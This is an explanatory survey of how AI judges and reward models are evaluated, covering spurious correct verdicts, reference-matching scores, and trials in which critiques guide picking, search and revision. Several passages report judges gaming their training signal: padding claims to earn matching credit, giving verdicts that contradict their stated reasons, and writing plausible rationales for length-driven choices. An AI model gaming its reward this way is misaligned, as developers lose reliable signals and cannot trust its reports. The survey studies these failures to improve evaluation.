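A reward model's accuracy can hide how often its explanations fail. RRM-32B, a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, gave the correct verdict in 74.7% of comparisons on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts were spurious, meaning that their explanations failed. In 1,000 comparisons, about 441 of the 747 correct verdicts would be spurious. The other 306 would have both a correct verdict and a sound explanation, which gives a fidelity score of 30.6%.

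| Judge | Type | Correct verdicts | Spurious share of these | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | General | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5, thinking | General | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking | General | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Specialised | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | General | 72.5% | 34.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
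| RM-R1-DS-32B | Specialised | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| RRM-32B | Specialised | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Accuracy varies by about 7 points across the models in the table, and fidelity by 43. The three specialised models, trained to judge, are no less accurate than the general Qwen models, but two of them give worse explanations. Qwen3-4B has a much higher fidelity score than RRM-32B, with an eighth of the parameters. Training on verdicts may be part of the reason, since it rewards a correct choice whatever the explanation. But RM-R1-Qwen-32B has a higher fidelity score than both general Qwen models, so specialised training doesn't always lead to poor explanations. Three specialised models built on different base models are too few to show whether the training is responsible.

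Lai and colleagues ran the same test on RewardBench 2, split into pairs, and on PPE-Preference, another set of human preferences. RRM-32B's spurious share was 36.7% on the first and 62.4% on the second, the highest of any model on both. The share may be lower on RewardBench 2 because the losing answers have clearer faults, which would give a judge fewer plausible wrong reasons to choose from. Lai and colleagues also trained policies with several of these judges and found that the fidelity score predicted the results much better than accuracy did.

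#### Thinking did not always help

Lai and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering give markedly fewer spurious verdicts. Their results support this for three of the four models they tested with and without thinking. On HelpSteer3, thinking cut the share of spurious verdicts from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5, from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for Qwen3-4B.

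DeepSeek-V3.2 is the exception. Thinking made its verdicts more accurate on all three datasets and its explanations worse.

| Dataset | Accuracy, without thinking → with | Spurious share, without thinking → with |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.9% → 77.5% | 24.9% → 29.5% |
| RewardBench 2 pairs | 90.2% → 91.9% | 13.9% → 18.9% |
| PPE-Preference | 66.4% → 66.8% | 24.0% → 26.2% |

The fidelity score fell each time, by between 1.3 and 3.2 points. This may be because the model worked out the details while thinking but left some of them out of its final judgement. If so, the problem is in the write-up rather than the comparison, but it would still matter to anyone who wants to use the critique. A developer who checked only accuracy would have turned thinking on without noticing the drop in fidelity.

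### How the matching rule changes the result

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses F1 instead of recall. A language model extracts the core arguments from the human's and the judge's critiques, leaving out minor complaints, and measures how much they overlap. The judge's critique counts as sound if the F1 is above 0.5.

Suppose people gave four core reasons and the judge lists five, three of which match. Its recall is 3/4, its precision is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.67, so it passes. If it lists eight reasons instead and only the same three match, its recall is still 3/4, but its F1 falls to exactly 0.5 and it fails. Recall alone would give both critiques the same score.

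By this measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had flawed critiques, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Lai and colleagues report 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on comparisons from the same dataset. The samples and prompts differed, but the stricter rule on extra arguments probably accounts for some of the gap. Rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and dataset.

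The paper also tested which grading method agrees best with people, using 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched 36 of the labels when it was asked directly whether each critique was sound, and 45 when it compared core arguments with a human critique. GPT-5-mini improved from 24, which is about chance, to 42. Recall over every human argument was the most accurate method, with 46, but the researchers chose F1 because recall encourages a judge in training to list extra arguments. Having a reference clearly helps, though the sample is too small to separate 45 from 46.

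Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, also separate omissions from mistakes. They take a list of key points that a good critique should cover and label each one as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matched points, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the score is

$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three of four points correctly and omits the fourth scores 0.86. If it gets the fourth point wrong instead, it scores 0.75. The lower score for an error suits revision, where describing a fault wrongly can do more harm than omitting it. However, the score counts only mistakes about the listed points, so a critique that covers all four correctly but adds an invented fifth fault still scores 1. The overlap measure in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* would give that critique a lower score.

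Li and colleagues designed the score for training judges, but most training pairs have no human critique. Using 12,000 pairs with human critiques, they trained one model to write the key points for a new pair of answers and another to label them. This makes the method easier to extend, but the key points for all other pairs are a model's predictions of what people would have said.

#### Gaming the match

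Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *RightDiff* why the limits on matching matter. They trained a judge partly on how well its stated differences between two answers matched a reference list. To prevent padding, they counted only the judge's first few claims, up to the number of items in the reference list. When they removed this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, and its spurious correctness rose from 5.1% to 6.8%. When they kept the limit but let one claim match several reference items, spurious correctness rose to 9.4%, because a broad statement could now earn credit several times.

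### Better verdicts with worse reasons

Several of these papers also trained a judge on verdicts alone and measured the quality of its reasons before and after. Chen and colleagues did this on HelpSteer3 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to write structured judgements. Its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but its recall of the reference evidence fell from 68.3% to 54.1% and its spurious correctness rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. Lai and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5% while its spurious share rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their 8-billion-parameter judge, however, hardly changed on either measure.

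Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts lowered their judge's rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, according to labels from DeepSeek-R1. The judge also made more claims that nobody could check against the answers. Checking evidence is harder than using a simple cue, and it earns no extra reward if both give the same verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, in proportion to how well the judge's reasons matched, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

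The gain was much smaller on creative writing, from 0.24 to 0.25, although training on verdicts alone had lowered that score to 0.17. The benefit of learning to give the same reasons as HelpSteer3's annotators therefore carried over only partly to other annotators and another kind of text.

### When the reference leaves out a good reason

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) objects that a reason can differ from the reference and still be valid. This happens in an example from Wang and colleagues' own paper, where the prompt claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. GPT-5 criticised an answer for assuming that the user meant Geoffrey Howe and overlooking Douglas Hurd, who also served in Thatcher's cabinet. An annotator had made a similar remark about Hurd's first name, but the model that split up the comments discarded it as extraneous.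 GPT-5 got no credit for the point but still scored 100% because it also gave all three reasons on the list.

The advert example is open to a similar objection. The user gave a "count limit" of 100 without saying what to count. The annotators took it to mean characters, but Wang and colleagues call it a word-count constraint at one point. The four adverts in A total 65 words, so a judge that applied a 100-word limit would have been right to pass A but would have lost a point for doing so.

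The lists also leave out strengths, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only faults. A judge that names a strength of the better answer may get no credit for it unless the list includes the other answer's lack of that strength.

Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but they consider this a small problem in practice. They argue that strong judges would fail often if the references often left out valid reasons, and GPT-5 with thinking fails on only 3% to 12% of its correct verdicts. This argument is fair for a test that looks only for the deciding factors, but it is weaker for rationale consistency, where the best models miss more than half of the listed points and nobody knows how many of their other points were valid.

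The reply is also weaker for two of the three datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. These have no human explanations, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references after seeing which answer should win. It was instructed to justify that result, using tone, brevity or formatting if it found no more important difference. People's preferences are often inconsistent, so some of these references must justify labels that were close to arbitrary. A judge could then fail for not matching an explanation that Gemini-3-Pro made up.

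#### Grading without a reference explanation

Sun and colleagues propose doing without reference explanations. They break a judge's explanation into separate claims and score three things:

- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it.
- **Coverage:** whether the explanation deals with the important differences between the answers.
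- **Decision support:** whether the claims that hold up are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a very low score on any one sharply lowers it. If a claim is false, every conclusion that depends on it also loses credit.

Decision support is the most unusual part because any criterion the judge did not discuss is given the worst possible score for the judge's verdict. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, and each criterion is scored from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). A judge picks A and shows that A is ahead on accuracy by at least 0.5, but says nothing about clarity. In the worst case, B is far clearer, and the total is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05. This is above zero, so the explanation supports the verdict. If the judge had shown only that A was far clearer, the worst-case total would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and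 the explanation would not support the verdict.

This catches cases that matching can miss, where every reason is true but the reasons together don't justify the choice. It still depends partly on a reference, because a language model has to list the important differences for the coverage score. That model sees the answers but not the judge's explanation or verdict, so it can't fit the list to them. Asking a language model directly whether a critique was sound worked poorly in the comparison of 49 critiques, and GPT-4's marks got worse without references in *CriticEval*. Checking one small claim at a time may be easier for the grading model than judging a whole critique.

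### One model as author, grader and contestant

In the tests by Lai and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, checked whether each judge's reasons matched them, and was one of the judges tested. It had the lowest spurious share on all three datasets. On PPE-Preference its accuracy was 62.7%, below RRM-32B's 65.1%, but only 1.6% of its correct verdicts were spurious. This would be expected if Gemini-3-Pro tends to repeat the reasons it gave in the reference when its verdict matches the label.

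To check Gemini-3-Pro's grading, Lai and colleagues had people grade 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations against the HelpSteer3 references. Gemini-3-Pro's decisions matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.90. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B also mostly agreed with Gemini-3-Pro, with F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91. Both checks test the matching of explanations to references, but not whether the references were right. The human check also included none of Gemini-3-Pro's own explanations, so it can't show whether the model grades its own more leniently.

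Its first place should therefore carry little weight. The comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is more reliable, because neither model wrote references or graded anything. On HelpSteer3, they were less than a point apart in accuracy but 19 points apart in spurious correctness. Gemini-3-Pro would have had to favour one of them heavily to produce that gap. The HelpSteer3 results are also the most trustworthy of the three sets, because its references drew on human comments.

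### Did the stated reasons lead to the verdict?

A judge might choose an answer because it is longer, then write a convincing paragraph about accuracy. If the paragraph matches the reference, every measure described so far would count the verdict as well founded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning often justifies a decision the model would have made anyway. They have the judge list its reasons first, which makes this less obvious but doesn't rule it out.

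In one of their experiments, a judge rewarded only for matching human reasons learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Rewarding the verdict as well fixed the contradiction, but a judge trained that way could still learn to produce the right verdict and suitable reasons without basing one on the other.

*RationalRewards* (2026) describes a partial check for reward models that judge generated images. A model is told which image was preferred and writes an explanation. The researchers keep the explanation only if the model can recover the preference from it when the label is hidden. This removes explanations that don't support the verdict, but it cannot show that the reasons came first, because the model knew the verdict before it wrote them.

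Changing the answers is a more direct test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model suggest features that might explain a reward model's preference, such as better reasoning or unnecessary length, that can each be added or removed with a minor edit. A researcher can then make the edit and see whether the preference changes. In the presentation example, the researcher would rewrite the bulleted advice as plain sentences. If the judge still prefers the sympathetic answer, the bullets were probably not decisive, whatever reason the judge gave. This method also works for models that output only a score, which matching cannot test.

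Whether a judge's stated reasons actually produced its verdict matters more in training than in revision. In training, the policy adapts to whatever drives the verdict, so a good explanation helps little if the judge is really rewarding length. In revision, the policy needs a critique that describes the fault accurately, and it matters little whether that description also produced the verdict.

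## Trials in which the judge helps a model answer

A critique can match an expert's list of faults and still not help the policy that receives it. To find out whether it helps, a researcher has to let the judge work with a policy and measure the resulting answers. These trials can test how well the judge selects answers and guides search, as well as how well it helps the policy revise its answers.

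### Three jobs in JETTS

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on all three jobs. Its benchmark, JETTS, pairs the judges with eight policies of 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. It has three datasets in mathematics, three in code and two in instruction following.

When the judge's task is to pick an answer, the policy writes ten answers to each question. One is its default answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next word, and the other nine are produced with some randomness. The judge either compares every pair of answers, which takes at least 45 comparisons, or rates each answer from 1 to 5.

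Search uses only the mathematics and code questions and treats each line as a step. The policy writes ten first lines and the judge keeps five. The policy then writes two possible next lines for each of the five, which makes ten candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the answers are finished. The judge then picks one of the finished answers.

For revision, the judge rates and criticises the default answer, and the policy can rewrite it up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version. Only six of the ten judges could do this, because the others don't write critiques of single answers.

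#### Normalized helpfulness

Raw accuracy would depend heavily on the policy and the dataset, so Zhou and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{perfect}} - p_{\text{default}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{perfect}}$ is the score of a selector that picks a right answer whenever there is one. Suppose the default answers score 60 and perfect selection would score 80. If the judge's picks score 64, helpfulness is 4/20, or 0.2. If they score 56, helpfulness is −0.2, and the developer would do better without the judge.

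A score of zero is therefore better than chance. Choosing at random among the ten answers scores −0.193 on average, because the nine random answers tend to be worse than the default one. A judge that scores −0.1 is better than chance but worse than no judge.

#### The measure for revision

Revision has no natural upper limit, since the policy might write something better than any of its earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues instead compare it with two simpler methods, keeping the default answer and picking among ten separate answers, and report the worse of the two ratios:

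$$\delta = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{revised}}}{p_{\text{picked}}},\ \frac{p_{\text{revised}}}{p_{\text{default}}}\right)$$

Suppose the default answers score 60, the answers the judge picks score 64, and the answers revised using its critiques score 62. The revised answers score 3% higher than the default answers but 3% lower than the picks, so the ratio is 0.97. The ratio is above 1 only when the revised answers outscore both the default answers and the picks.

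This is a sensible test of whether revision is worthwhile, but a poor way to rank critics. If another judge's picks score only 58 and its critiques also lead to revised answers that score 62, its ratio is 1.03. That judge gets a higher ratio because its picks are worse, even though the revised answers are equally good.

### Picking, search and critiques gave different winners

The table gives averages for seven of the ten judges, with two kinds of score-only model for comparison. A dash means that the combination was not tested.

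| Model | Picking | Search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | **0.177** | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
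| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | **0.195** | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Two of the three 70B judges beat the best outcome reward model at picking the best answer, and the third came close. The outcome models had at most 27 billion parameters, and they score each answer once instead of comparing every pair. In search, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters beat every judge, including the 70B ones. It was trained on mathematics but also did reasonably well on code.

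The averages combine very different results across subjects. Judges helped most with instruction following, somewhat less with mathematics, and mostly made code worse. But on the two mathematics datasets where Zhou and colleagues could take a majority vote over the ten answers, no judge reliably beat that vote.

Rating answers one at a time worked worse than comparing pairs, mainly because the judges were too lenient. Some judges gave all ten answers the same high rating, which makes the choice between them random. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this problem in a judge that can also compare answers directly.

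#### Two judges that looked alike on RewardBench

The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic differ by only about four points on RewardBench, but in JETTS the 70B version achieved more than four times as much of the possible improvement when picking among candidate answers (0.177 against 0.039). A developer who looked only at RewardBench could reasonably choose the 8B version to save computing costs.

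Zhou and colleagues think style cues in RewardBench probably explain part of the difference, since all ten answers in JETTS come from the same policy. Small differences in pairwise skill also have more chances to matter when the judge picks from ten answers.

Small judges did especially poorly with strong policies. In mathematics, judges with about a tenth of the policy's parameters made its answers worse on average, both when they picked among candidate answers and when they guided the search for one.

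### Can picking stand in for search?

Picking and search scores were highly correlated in JETTS. The rank correlation between the ten judges' average scores on the two tasks is 0.89, even though the picking average includes instruction following and the search average doesn't. Zhou and colleagues suggest using picking as a stand-in when search would take too much computing. The correlation is evidence against needing a separate test for every role.

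Some of that agreement comes from the benchmark's design. The search ends with the judge picking among finished answers, so a judge that picks well has an advantage even if its earlier choices were poor. The benchmark also did not test the process reward model at picking or the outcome reward models in search. Those are the models most likely to be good at one job and bad at the other, and Zhou and colleagues make an exception for work on process judging.

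Search also depends on value estimates rather than on finding mistakes, so its strong correlation with picking says little about error finding.

#### Fixed choices between next steps

*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges that read images, separates search from picking a finished solution more sharply. Its 9,745 cases are built from questions in science, mathematics and common sense that come with written solutions. They cover three jobs: marking steps, choosing among five complete solutions, and choosing between two possible next steps. In the next-step cases, which test search, the judge sees the question and the steps so far, but not how the solution ends. No policy continues from the chosen step, so a bad early choice doesn't affect later steps.

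| Model | Marking steps | Choosing solutions | Choosing next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 29.6 | 40.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | **64.4** | **75.9** | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 73.7 | **77.1** |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.0 | 75.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.1 | 67.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 55.8 | 49.4 |

Qwen2-VL-7B is 12 points better than the other 7B model at choosing solutions but 19 points worse at choosing next steps. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.57, clearly lower than in JETTS. Both correlations are imprecise because there are so few models, but using performance on one task as a stand-in for the other looks less safe here.

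GPT-4o's lead in search is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the faulty steps and build the branches, so it may have recognised its own output. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to score the steps, then reviewed the cases that were easy for that model and removed some, which could have made the test harder for other Gemini models.

The search score also exaggerates gaps in accuracy. It averages F1 with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect choices. On balanced choices between two steps, each extra point of accuracy adds about 1.5 points to that average. GPT-4o chose correctly about 85% of the time and Gemini about 71%, so the 14-point gap in accuracy appears as 21 points in the table.

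#### Whole answers or individual steps?

Tu and colleagues tested how well judges pick among solutions written by a real policy. GPT-4o wrote 24 solutions to each question in five existing datasets with images, and seven judges scored every step from 1 to 5. The study treated ranking solutions by the last step's score as outcome judgement and ranking them by all the step scores as process judgement.

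Outcome judgement and process judgement performed almost equally. Outcome judgement was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on four datasets, and process judgement was ahead by 1.7 points on the fifth, which has photographs of everyday scenes. Averaging the last two steps did slightly better than using only the last step on the two datasets where Tu and colleagues tried it.

The results depended more on what the question required than on the method. Picking raised accuracy by about 3 points over the default answer on mathematics problems that put most of the information in the text, but lowered it by about 2 points on problems that depended mainly on the image. A judge that reads text well can therefore still lower accuracy if it has trouble checking claims against an image.

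Tu and colleagues then built ViLBench by keeping 600 questions on which process judgement had done better than outcome judgement, so process judgement's advantage on this set is partly a result of the selection. The advantage was 3.0 points for answers from GPT-4o, which had also written the answers used for the selection, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.0 points for the other three policies. Most of the advantage seems to be specific to GPT-4o's answers, so the first five datasets are better evidence about the two methods.

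### Why the critiques in JETTS didn't help

None of the six critics in JETTS reached a revision ratio of 1 on average. Revision sometimes beat the default answer and sometimes beat picking, but it did not clearly beat both on any dataset. Instruction following declined the most, by up to 10%.

The ranking of the critics by revision ratio deserves little attention. Themis had the best ratio but was the worst of the ten judges at picking answers. Among the six critics, the rankings by revision ratio and by picking are almost opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.83, as expected from a formula that sets a higher bar for better pickers. A judge whose critiques changed nothing would score exactly 1 if its picks were no better than the default answer.

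The policies often made few revisions. Llama-3.1-8B revised more than the others, but the judge still most often chose the original answer as the final one. The revisions also rarely produced anything new, and even a perfect selector would have found fewer good answers among them than among ten separate attempts.

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found two common problems. The judge sometimes gave a high score to a wrong answer because it was easy to follow, so the policy got no signal to look for the mistake. In other cases, the judge criticized minor points of style in a correct answer, and the policy occasionally replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

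These judges predate most models that reason at length, so their failure doesn't show that critiques can't work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that check answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. Picking, search and revision all improved the answers, by different amounts. However, a judge with such a list can reveal what the final grader will look for, which may make revision easier than it would be without the list.

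### What a revision score measures

The quality of a revised answer depends on both the policy and the critique. The revision may be better than the original because the critique was good, because the policy had another try, or because the judge revealed the answer. A trial that doesn't separate these causes can make a useless judge look helpful.

#### The feedback experiment in VLRMBench

Ruan and colleagues used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL as both policy and judge on three sets of mathematics problems with images. The judge analysed the errors in the policy's solution, and the policy answered again, given that analysis. The correction rate is the number of questions the policy got right in the second round divided by the number it got wrong in the first.

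| Policy | Judge | Average correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 7.0% |
| 7B | 72B | 21.0% |
| 72B | 7B | 6.4% |
| 72B | 72B | 10.8% |

Ruan and colleagues describe the average of these rates, 11.3%, as a gain from the judge's feedback. But they don't describe a run in which the policy tried again without feedback, so we can't tell how much of that 11.3% the critiques caused. A rate of 6% or 7% could easily come from a second attempt alone.

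The 14-point gap between the two judges of the 7B policy is better evidence. Both judges were tested with the same policy and questions, so a second attempt alone would have helped equally in both cases. The larger judge must have supplied something useful, though that may have been the right answer rather than a good explanation of the error.

The experiment's results also don't include the number of right answers that became wrong. If a policy gets 60 of 100 questions right and critiques fix 8 of the 40 wrong answers, the correction rate is 20%. But if the critiques also make 8 of the right answers wrong, accuracy stays at 60%.

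It isn't clear whether the judge was given any correct answers to criticise. If Ruan and colleagues used only wrong answers and reused the prompt from their error-explaining task, which states that there are errors, the judge had information it would lack in real use.

#### Counting repairs and damage separately

*Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) shows why the counts of repaired and spoiled answers both matter. A policy got 124 of 200 answers right before it received feedback on its arithmetic. Full feedback repaired five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones, leaving 126 right. Narrower feedback repaired one and spoiled none, leaving 125 right. The final scores are almost equal, but a developer who mainly wants to avoid damage might prefer the narrower feedback. The counts are too small to show that it would do less damage in general.

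*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which several models acted together as the judge and flagged 877 solutions, 505 of which had right answers. The policy then tried again using either detailed comments or "step anchors" as feedback. The step anchors appear to do little more than point to the faulty step.

| Feedback | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after retry |
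|---|---|---|---|
| Step anchors | 39.2% | 5.3% | 71.2% |
| Detailed comments | 48.7% | 3.6% | 76.2% |

Detailed comments were better on both counts, which suggests that explaining a fault helps more than only locating it. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test a retry without feedback, so some of the rise from the original 57.6% may come from the second attempt alone. This doesn't affect the five-point difference between the two kinds of feedback.

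#### Policies that ignore the critique

Some policies often repeat their previous answer after receiving feedback. In the coding tests of *Seq@K* (2026), 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The same critic would therefore look much worse paired with Qwen3 Coder Flash than with Gemini 3 Flash. Two critics are comparable only if they are tested with the same policy, and preferably with the same several policies.

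Critiques written by people can show how much feedback a policy can use. Lan and colleagues gave an older open-weight model, InternLM2-20B, feedback from three sources. On tasks with checkable answers, its correction score was 7.2 with feedback from Llama2-70B, 10.3 with its own feedback and 50.5 with feedback that people had corrected. Evidently, the model's inability to revise wasn't the only reason for the low scores. The human feedback may have contained the solution, so 50.5 is better treated as an upper limit than as a score critics should aim for.

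#### When the critic writes the correction

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has each model criticise a solution and then write the corrected version itself, without a separate policy. It uses eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and counts a critique as good if the corrected answer is right.

Their reason was that verdicts are a poor guide to critique quality. When people checked critiques from the 2024 benchmark CriticBench, 81.3% had the right verdict, but almost a third of those were of low quality. Of all the low-quality critiques, 86% had the right verdict and would have passed a check of the verdict alone. The checkers also rated most of the critiques with wrong verdicts as high quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found the opposite for judges that compare two answers, so the link between a wrong verdict and a bad critique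 may depend on the task.

A right correction can also be misleading, because the model may ignore the solution it was given, solve the problem from scratch and get full marks for a critique it didn't need. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. It also helps to compare the model's accuracy after its critique with its accuracy when it answers the same questions without seeing a solution. If both are 80%, the critique has probably added nothing.

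In that comparison, only OpenAI's o1-mini improved on its direct score when models criticised their own solutions. The older kind of model, which doesn't reason at length first, could score below its direct score. o1-mini also gained the most from criticising other models' solutions, although its direct scores were similar to theirs.

### Drawings: verdicts for strong policies, advice for weak ones

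TikZ is a language for drawing diagrams with code. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) asked policies to make 100 changes to existing TikZ drawings, such as removing the teeth from a shark. A policy that misreads the code may remove the fins instead. No program can check such a change reliably, so a judge examines the code, the picture or both, gives a score, and describes what is still wrong. The policy gets up to five attempts.

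Eight people rated the drawings, so Reux and colleagues could check the judges' verdicts separately from their feedback. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an F1 of 0.815 at recognising perfect changes when the policy was also Gemini. Accepting every drawing would have done nearly as well. Another judge in the study reached its best F1 on Gemini's drawings, 0.751, with a threshold of zero, which accepts every drawing.

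Gemini's score of 0.765 on drawings by Qwen3-VL-30B, a weaker policy, is more impressive because far fewer of those drawings were perfect. Qwen's best score on its own drawings was 0.458, and only 30% of the drawings it accepted at that level were perfect.

To measure how much the feedback helped, Reux and colleagues included a fake judge that always returned the sentence "The customization is not applied, please apply it." That sentence contains no information about the drawing, so any benefit comes from trying again. They also included a judge that returned only a score, based on the drawing's similarity to drawings that people had rated perfect.

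Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect changes out of 100. Gemini's feedback raised that to between 33 and 36, while the fake judge and the score-only judge raised it to between 28 and 30. A good part of the improvement therefore came without any advice. Qwen's feedback on its own drawings helped about as much as the fixed sentence, so its critiques apparently added nothing beyond the extra attempt.

The results were different for Gemini, which began with about 75 perfect changes. Its own feedback added at most two, and the fixed sentence lowered the total because it prompted the policy to change drawings that were already right. The score-only judge did best, with 85. It could stop the policy once a drawing was good and let it continue otherwise. A developer couldn't use this judge, since it needs the perfect drawings in advance, but its result shows how much a strong policy can gain from accurate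 verdicts alone.

Reux and colleagues also read 138 cases of feedback together with the drawings before and after. Some of the feedback was wrong, and some was correct but too vague, gave no direction, left out a fault or strayed from the original request. Policies reached a perfect drawing only when the feedback avoided most or all of these problems. The policy also had to be able to apply the feedback, and Qwen often responded with changes that made no visible difference.

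### Code: checkable evidence of a bug

Programming contests allow a stricter check. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ARBITER that reads a problem and a program, runs its own tests, and returns a verdict, a written diagnosis, and a short script that produces a counterexample, an input on which the program should fail. A separate system then checks whether the input is legal and makes the program fail.

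This allows verdicts and evidence to be scored separately, and the two scores can rank models very differently. One test set has 1,046 programs with subtle bugs that standard tests had missed. Without tools, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that ARBITER is based on rejected 87.6% of them but broke only 10.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected fewer, 75.7%, but broke 67.1%. Every program in this set is faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect verdict score.

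Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to test verdicts more fairly. It contains 900 programs, a third of them correct, for problems from 2026 contests. With tools but no special training, the Qwen model gave the right verdict on 71.4% of the programs. Training raised that to 87.4%. Across all the test sets, training also raised the share of faulty programs the model broke from 40.6% to 62.7%.

A working counterexample doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right, so three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses by hand. They judged 83% correct. Counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others. They are therefore a good signal, but scoring by counterexample alone would fail more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses.

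#### Picking programs

ARBITER was very good at picking correct programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, a 30B policy wrote 64 programs per problem. A random choice solved 66.2% of the problems, and a perfect choice would have solved 86.3%. ARBITER's choice solved 82.6% after one review of each program and 84.6% after eight. On a scale like the one in JETTS, but with random choice as 0 and perfect choice as 1, ARBITER scores about 0.82 with one review per program.

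Most JETTS judges made code worse, but they had to judge it without running it. Being able to run the program probably explains much of the difference, along with a newer base model and training for this one task.

#### Repairing programs

Deng and colleagues had two policies revise the same starting programs up to eight times. One group of runs received no feedback, only the previous program and a request to improve it. Another group received the official contest verdict and score. Three other groups received different parts of ARBITER's output. The table shows the best score from up to eight submissions on the easiest and hardest of three sets of problems.

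| Feedback | Qwen3.6-35B, easy | Qwen3.6-35B, hard | GPT-OSS-120B, easy | GPT-OSS-120B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 69.5 | 9.5 | 73.8 | 12.8 |
| None | 93.6 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 98.1 | 17.4 | 94.3 | 35.5 |
| ARBITER: verdict, counterexample | 92.5 | 13.4 | **96.8** | 35.8 |
| ARBITER: verdict, diagnosis | **100.0** | **20.1** | 95.4 | **39.1** |
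| ARBITER: all three | 95.8 | 19.3 | 96.0 | 38.3 |

Trying again without feedback produced most of the improvement. On easy problems, Qwen gained 30.5 points with a verdict and diagnosis, and 24.1 points with no feedback. Across the four columns, retrying alone accounts for between 60% and 79% of the gain. Without this control, the whole gain would have looked like the judge's effect.

Keeping the best of eight submissions also hides revisions that make a program worse. When Qwen had to submit a single program after eight revisions without feedback, its score on easy problems fell from 69.5 to 52.4, so it must have spoiled many programs that partly worked. With ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis, it reached 95.6. Some of that difference arose because the policy kept the first program that ARBITER accepted instead of revising it further.

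The diagnosis did better than the counterexample in ten of twelve comparisons between runs with the same verdicts and stopping rule. Adding the counterexample to the diagnosis lowered the score in nine of the twelve. The counterexample gave the policy only the script that generates the input, not an explanation of what went wrong, and many reviews had no script.

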